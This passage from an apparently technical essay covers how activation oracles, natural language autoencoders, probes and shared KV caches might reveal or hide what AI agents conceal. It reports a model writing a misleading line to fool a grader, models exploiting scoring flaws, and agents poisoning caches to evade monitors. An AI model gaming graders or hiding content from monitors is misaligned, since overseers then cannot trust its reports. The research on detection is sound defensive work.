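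Training an oracle on a particular model can also make it worse at detecting what that model conceals. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting the oracles to get better at reading those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model recovered the secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and only 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside this last group, so these oracles had received the information but failed to report it. A likely reason is that the trace of the word was in all their training examples, whatever the right answer was, so they learned to ignore it. If so, an oracle trained specially for the order agent could be worst at detecting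 whatever that agent always conceals.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need questions, and a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

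loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is the description V writes for h

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Both halves start as copies of the model they will read. They first train on Claude's summaries of the text the model was processing, which include guesses about what the model would be attending to. Then they train together on the reconstruction loss, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. Without the training on summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

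The method is meant to keep the verbaliser from leaving out anything important. If the order agent's activations encode that the address looks wrong, a description that omits this should lead to a worse reconstruction.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss compares activations with activations and never checks whether the description is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can make up for this. Take any NLA and a rule σ that rewrites text reversibly, such as swapping "valid" and "invalid" wherever they occur. Let the new verbaliser apply the rule to its description, and let the new reconstructor undo it before rebuilding the activation:

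V′(h) = σ(V(h)) and R′(z) = R(σ⁻¹(z)), so R′(V′(h)) = R(V(h))

All the reconstructions and scores stay the same, but an auditor reading the new descriptions would mistake every valid order for an invalid one and vice versa. The style penalty makes such a complete swap unlikely in practice. The proof shows only that a high score doesn't rule it out.

The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Without a description, the reconstructor's average loss is 2 whichever direction it guesses. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But if the reconstructor then guesses "right", its loss is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which still averages 2,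 so the verbaliser gets no reward for the information. Lek and colleagues propose a reward that takes such information into account. In their tests, it slowed the growth of invented claims but didn't eliminate them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can identify a state without describing it correctly. It contrasts reconstruction scores with tests that intervene on the model. Anthropic researchers had found a component in Claude that seemed to represent Texas when the model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with the component for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the component represented, the experiment could have shown it. A reconstruction score is not an independent test in this way, because the reconstructor learned from the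 descriptions it is supposed to check.

### Invented details

Many of the details in the descriptions are invented. Lek and colleagues had a language model check descriptions from four of Anthropic's released NLAs against the text each target model had been reading. Depending on the NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support 76.3% to 92.6% of the claims. These rates may overstate the errors, because a claim about the model's processing might be true without any support in the text. One of Lek and colleagues' own NLAs made a clearer error. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the full name as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

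A second model that read only the same descriptions correctly answered questions about the source, such as its topic or sentiment, 79% to 86% of the time. It also picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

An NLA can score well even when its descriptions are almost entirely false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for an NLA's initial training. That NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA was not very accurate either, since its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training on reconstruction. One possible explanation for the first NLA's high score is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most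 of what the reconstructor needs. In a more encouraging experiment from the same paper, Claude ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Training on reconstruction removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, because it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. In one of Anthropic's released NLAs, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The test misses some claims that matter, so 2% is a lower bound. Rewording the whole description also made little difference, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. These results suggest that the score reflects the gist of the text and depends little on its particular facts.

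### Private codes

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they can develop a code that works only between them. For example, the verbaliser might write "red mirror" whenever the activation encodes a blue lamp, and the loss stays low as long as the reconstructor learns the same association.

Dingeto looked for such codes in small artificial worlds where the true content of every activation was known. They appeared in all five runs of standard training as false wording that the reconstruction depended on. To confirm that the code was private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

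It is less clear whether codes matter in full-size NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' descriptions, shuffled the order of the points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes hidden in the phrasing, but weaker evidence against codes of Dingeto's kind, because a French translation of "red mirror" still refers to a red mirror. Denamganaï gave descriptions from two released NLAs to reconstructors from other NLAs. An outside reconstructor did as well as the original on Qwen's descriptions, but the original did better in some tests on Gemma's, which suggests some private convention. Auditors had trouble with the descriptions from both, though, so codes can't be the main problem.

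### What the descriptions have revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than relying on each sentence, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by other means. Used this way, the descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

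Another case is almost exactly the mismatch in the payments agent example. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. Its visible output contained no explanation, but the descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader.

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model that it had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Automated auditors with an NLA could identify this root cause of the model's behavior without seeing its training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe how a model's activations changed when it learned a secret word. They recovered the word for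 most of the models they tried.

An intervention experiment supports some of the descriptions, which correctly indicated that Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but argue that they don't settle what kind of state the description refers to. They make the same argument about signs that a model believes it is being tested. Those signs became rarer when Anthropic made the test prompts more realistic. That would happen if the signs reflected a belief, but also if they reflected a state that only registers how artificial a prompt looks.

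Denamganaï's results are the most relevant evidence for checking a message. Language models read a description and had to pick the true account of a conversation from several that differed in one or two claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, they scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript. It was much easier to tell which of several conversations a description came from. An auditor could therefore learn that the order agent was thinking about an address, but probably not whether it thought the address was right.

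Reading activations would be most valuable for questions about the model's own processing, because the transcript doesn't help answer them. Denamganaï tested whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe detected this from the activations, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint. An auditor with a specific question and labelled examples may therefore do better with a probe, and could use an NLA to decide which questions to ask.

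### Who can read the activations

All these methods need the sender's activations, but the payments agent normally receives only text. If the order agent runs on an open-weight model, the payments agent could download the same model, but it couldn't recompute the activations without the order agent's full context, including its private instructions. If the model is closed, the payments agent doesn't have the weights either.

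Someone else would have to read the activations. The order agent's provider has them, but also has an interest in the result. An outside auditor is more neutral but needs deep access to the model, since oracles and NLAs start as copies of the model they read, and Cooney and colleagues trained their probes separately for each model. The auditor may also have to repeat the work when the provider updates the agent. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA usually still works after light fine-tuning, though it can't be assumed to work after heavier changes. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so it is better suited to investigating a disputed refund than to screening every message, while a probe uses little enough compute to do both.

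The provider could also run the probe itself and prove that it did. Attested hardware could run the order agent's model and the probe together, then sign the score and the message. A cryptographic proof of the model's computation could cover the probe with little extra computation, because a linear probe adds only one weighted sum. The payments agent could then verify that a particular probe had produced this score from the activations behind this message, without seeing the activations or the private context.

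It would still have to trust whoever chose the probe and its threshold, since a provider could attest the output of a probe that never flags anything. An auditor could choose them instead and publish their fingerprint. But no attestation can show that a high score means a lie or that a low one means honesty. A probe that catches 5% of trained lies will catch no more of them on attested hardware. And if the provider used the score to train the order agent, the agent might learn to lie in ways the probe misses.

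Dingeto suggests training the sender's model so that chosen information stays easy to read from its activations. During training, simple classifiers predict that information from the activations, and the model is rewarded when they succeed. Dingeto tried this on a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters. A new probe could then distinguish true from false claims about the chosen content with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the training. When an adversary rewrote the descriptions to deceive the reconstructor, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to chance.

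A shop could ask for an order agent with this kind of training, but somebody would have to supply the right answers. In Dingeto's experiment, software could label these automatically because they were facts about which words a text contained. The shop could label whether the return period had expired in much the same way, but it has no such labels for whether the agent doubts an order.

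## Exchanging activations instead of words

If the order agent's activations hold something its message leaves out, the agent could send the activations themselves. The payments agent runs on a language model, which already computes with such numbers, so it could use them without first turning them into words. Since 2025, several research groups have built agents that communicate this way, mainly to make them faster and more accurate rather than more honest.

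### The argument that language is lossy

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that language is a poor medium for systems that compute with vectors. They treat a message as a function of the sender's internal state, and many different states produce the same text. The order agent might write "The order is valid" both when nothing looks wrong and when it has noticed an odd address and decided to ignore it. The receiver has to guess the sender's state from the text and will almost always get it slightly wrong. Over several rounds, each agent builds on the other's wrong guesses and the errors accumulate. Zhou and colleagues accept that language lets people read and supervise the exchange.

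The argument shows that words lose information, but the receiver may not need that information. For example, the payments agent can decide on a refund without reproducing the order agent's entire state. Sending activations would close the representational gap only if the sender sent the activations its model actually computed and the receiver drew the right conclusions from them.

### Passing a cache between copies of a model

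When a language model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer computes a third list, the query q, and compares it with all the earlier keys. It then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best:

output = softmax(q · K ÷ √d) × V

K and V contain all the keys and values so far, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

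*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu et al., 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which agents running on the same model pass on their caches. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, and only the solver writes text. The others feed the activations from the model's last layer back in as the next input, adjusted to resemble an ordinary token. After up to 80 such steps, software copies the agent's whole cache and places it in front of the next agent's cache, layer by layer. The next agent continues as if it had processed the earlier text and run those steps itself.

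Zou and colleagues prove that this transfer is "lossless", meaning that the receiver's output is the same as if it had taken in the sender's outputs directly. This is because the same model would have computed the same keys and values. The theorem does not establish how well the receiver uses the information it receives.

### Translating caches between models

Two different models can't simply swap caches, because the same numbers mean different things in each. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network, called a fuser, to translate. Both models first read the same text. Software matches up their tokens, then their layers, starting from the last. At each pair of layers, the fuser computes a correction to the receiver's cache:

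new cache = receiver's cache + gate × fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

The gate is a learned switch that controls whether a layer gets the correction. Training changes only the fuser and its gates, not the two models. The receiver needs to keep its own cache. When a translation of the sender's cache replaced it, average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 48.0% to 20.7%, which is no better than guessing.

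### The reported gains

Over nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate than text-exchanging agents when the agents worked in sequence, and 4.6% more accurate when several specialists reported to a summariser. These seem to be relative improvements, because the sequential version's gains on individual benchmarks average only about 1.5 percentage points. LatentMAS also ran about four times as fast and produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens.

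With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as the receiver, Fu and colleagues' method was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than text, depending on the sender. In one comparison, an answer took 445 milliseconds with caches and 1,596 with text. Text was slower mostly because the sender had to write its message one token at a time.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on using a different model as the sender. Fine-tuning the receiver alone gave an average accuracy of 41.5%. Fusing its cache with one from an identical copy gave 46.4%, and fusing it with one from a different model gave 48.0%. About three quarters of the improvement over fine-tuning appeared without any knowledge from another model.

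### Swapping in another question's cache

Better answers don't prove that the receiver used the information in the sender's cache. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) tested whether it did by replacing the cache with one the sender had produced for a different question.

They started with questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender read four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given word. With LatentMAS and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly. When the sender had read irrelevant facts instead, the receiver was right 24% of the time, about the rate for guessing. When the receiver was given another question's cache, it did even worse, because it usually gave the answer that fitted the other question's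 facts. A cache can evidently carry facts that the receiver uses, even when they mislead it.

The result was very different on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could work out the answer itself. On school mathematics, the same model scored 93.68% whether it received the right cache or one from a different question. In all seven combinations of Qwen model and benchmark, the effect of having the right cache was smaller than 2.8 percentage points, a margin Cheng and colleagues took from LatentMAS's reported gain. On medical questions, setting the whole cache to zero lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it for another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

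The margin is wide if the average gain was really about 1.5 points, and in one of the seven combinations the right cache helped by 1.5 points. A smaller audit, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), also found that content sometimes matters on ordinary benchmarks. LatentMAS's messages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on harder mathematics by 15 points. Messages from other questions raised it by 8.3 points, so the content of the right message accounted for the remaining 6.7.

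Cheng and colleagues also gave the invented facts to two other systems, Fu and colleagues' and KVComm, which sends only some of the cache's layers:

| System | Right cache | Another question's cache | Facts in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 99.8% |

Cache-to-Cache transferred no detectable facts, perhaps because its fuser was trained on cases where both models read the same text. Two of the three systems that replace text lost most of the content, while almost none was lost when the models used text. However, the text column was only meant to check that the questions were answerable, and short facts are easy to write down.

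### Groups with a malicious member

In *When Latent Agents Lie* (June 2026), Brito and Baquero gave each of several specialist agents part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short visible statement and its full cache. In a comparison group, specialists sent only text.

When the specialists were honest, the groups using caches answered 33.8% of 65 questions correctly, while those using text answered 23.1%. The difference is seven questions and could be chance, but on a second benchmark with 7,405 questions the scores were 45.0% and 24.4%. The caches for one question from the smaller set took up about 279 megabytes.

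Brito and Baquero then compromised one specialist per question. Some attacks altered the part of its cache that came from its "thinking" steps and left its visible statement alone. The text groups faced roughly comparable attacks on their statements:

| What the compromised specialist does | Correct with caches | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (honest) | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| Argues for a false answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
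| Replaces the numbers with random ones | 0% | 29.2% |
| Multiplies the numbers by eight | 0% | 30.8% |
| Reverses the numbers' signs | 35.4% | 27.7% |

The score with caches and without an attack comes from a repeat run and is one question lower than before. The text groups did better under attack, but the largest difference is six questions, so this is probably chance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to caches, because text can't be multiplied by eight as a cache can. It still shows that one member can ruin the group's answer through a channel that nobody is reading, while its visible statement looks normal.

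Checking the visible statements was a poor defence. In the attack where a specialist argued for a false answer, the checker rejected 33 of the 65 malicious specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones. Against the random and multiplied caches, this check brought accuracy back to only about 15%. A check for unusually large numbers caught every altered cache in those two attacks without rejecting an honest one, and accuracy returned to 33.8% and 38.5%.

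But an attacker that knows about this check can evade it. Brito and Baquero used the coordinator's weights to find numbers of normal size that did the most damage. Accuracy fell to 7.7%, and the check caught none of the 65 caches. A trained detector also caught none once the attacker accounted for it, and relying on it was slightly worse than dropping a specialist at random.

The most reliable defence was a cryptographic code that ties a cache to its sender, its session and its visible statement. In a replay of the experiments, it accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that someone had altered after sending. The coordinator can ignore a rejected cache and use the rest. The code doesn't protect against a malicious specialist, which can produce a valid code for a harmful cache.

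### Cache watermarks

In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (November 2026) proposed putting a watermark in the cache itself. Each key and value in their model has 128 numbers. The sender's software slightly raises or lowers 16 of them, and a secret key determines which 16 and in which direction. A verifier with the same secret key multiplies these numbers by the expected signs and averages them. The ordinary content mostly cancels out and the watermark adds up, so the average measures how strongly the watermark is present.

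Across 1,500 transfers, caches scored at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one, so the watermark identifies whose key marked a cache. It had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy. When the key also depended on the question, only 1 of 500 attempts to reuse an old cache succeeded.

Beheshti and Xu also present the watermark as a detector of tampering, but their results don't support this for the basic check, which accepts any score above 0.01. One attack cut the agents' accuracy from 92.4% to 1.0% and still left an average score of 0.036, so the check would have accepted those caches. Beheshti and Xu count this as a success because the watermark survived. A stricter cut-off wouldn't solve the problem, since another attack cut accuracy to 1.4% and left a score of 0.302, within the normal range. Comparing scores layer by layer identified all 17 altered layers in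 one test, but only by averaging over 500 samples. Brito and Baquero's code is better for detecting changes in transit because any change to the cache invalidates the code.

Unlike the code, the watermark can show that an intermediate agent discarded the planner's work. Each agent adds to the cache it received, so the planner's mark should still be there when the cache reaches the last agent. The watermark can help show where a cache came from, but Beheshti and Xu say they can't detect an agent that reads its input, adds a valid watermark and deliberately produces biased content.

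### Why a faithful copy isn't enough

An operator who controls an agent's software can make it send any numbers, and doesn't need to optimise them. For example, the order agent's operator could run the model on an invented history in which Alice approved the refund, then send the resulting cache. The payments agent would continue as if it had read that history. A proof of inference wouldn't expose this, because the model did process the invented history.

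Even an honest copy of the cache has to be interpreted. The payments agent continues the computation from the cache, rather than receiving it as a report about another agent that it can weigh and question. If both agents run on the same model, the payments agent is in roughly the same state as the order agent was before it wrote its message. A model that can't put its own doubt into words, like Qwen in Ferrara's test, may do no better with doubt inherited from a copy of itself. Retrieving a fact that the sender read, as in Cheng and colleagues' test, is probably easier than recognising a doubt that the sender never stated.

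The payments agent also inherits whatever influenced the order agent. A LatentMAS cache covers the sender's whole context, including an angry letter or instructions hidden in a web page. A short text message might have left these out, so the receiver is better off without some of the information that text loses.

People lose the most when agents exchange activations, because they can no longer read what the agents send each other. If a customer disputes a refund, for example, an investigator can read a log of messages but not 279 megabytes of numbers. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that turns its hidden steps into text, but that text can be wrong, as the output of activation verbalisers often is. Sharing caches also requires both agents to use the same model or a fuser trained for their pair of models, so it suits agents within one company better than the independent agents that A2A connects.

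### Sending words and activations together

These problems are a reason to send a cache alongside a text message rather than instead of one. The text gives people a record and can create commitments, while the cache can supply detail that would take too long to write. Brito and Baquero's specialists already sent both, but their checker read only the text, so it couldn't detect conflicts between the two.

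Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, compare the sender's published statement with its cache. An auditor works out what the statement implies about several specific facts, and a small trained reader estimates from the cache how likely each implied answer is. The auditor averages the logarithms of these probabilities and raises an alarm if the average is too low. In an artificial test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method caught 93.1% of cases where someone had substituted a different cache, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

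A sender that knows how the check works could get around it. To keep the reader small, Wang and colleagues give it a compressed version of the cache from only four layers. The compression removes some changes to the cache, so the reader can't detect them, but the receiver gets the full cache and may act on them. A sender that makes up a statement and a cache consistent with it would also pass. Like a probe, the reader also needs labelled examples, which the shop doesn't have for "I am confident".

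A shop that uses both channels could therefore let the cache count against a refund but never in favour of one. Ordinary software would release the money only if the text and its attached evidence justified it, and would refer the case to a person if the text and the cache didn't match. A forged cache could delay a valid refund but couldn't get an invalid one paid.
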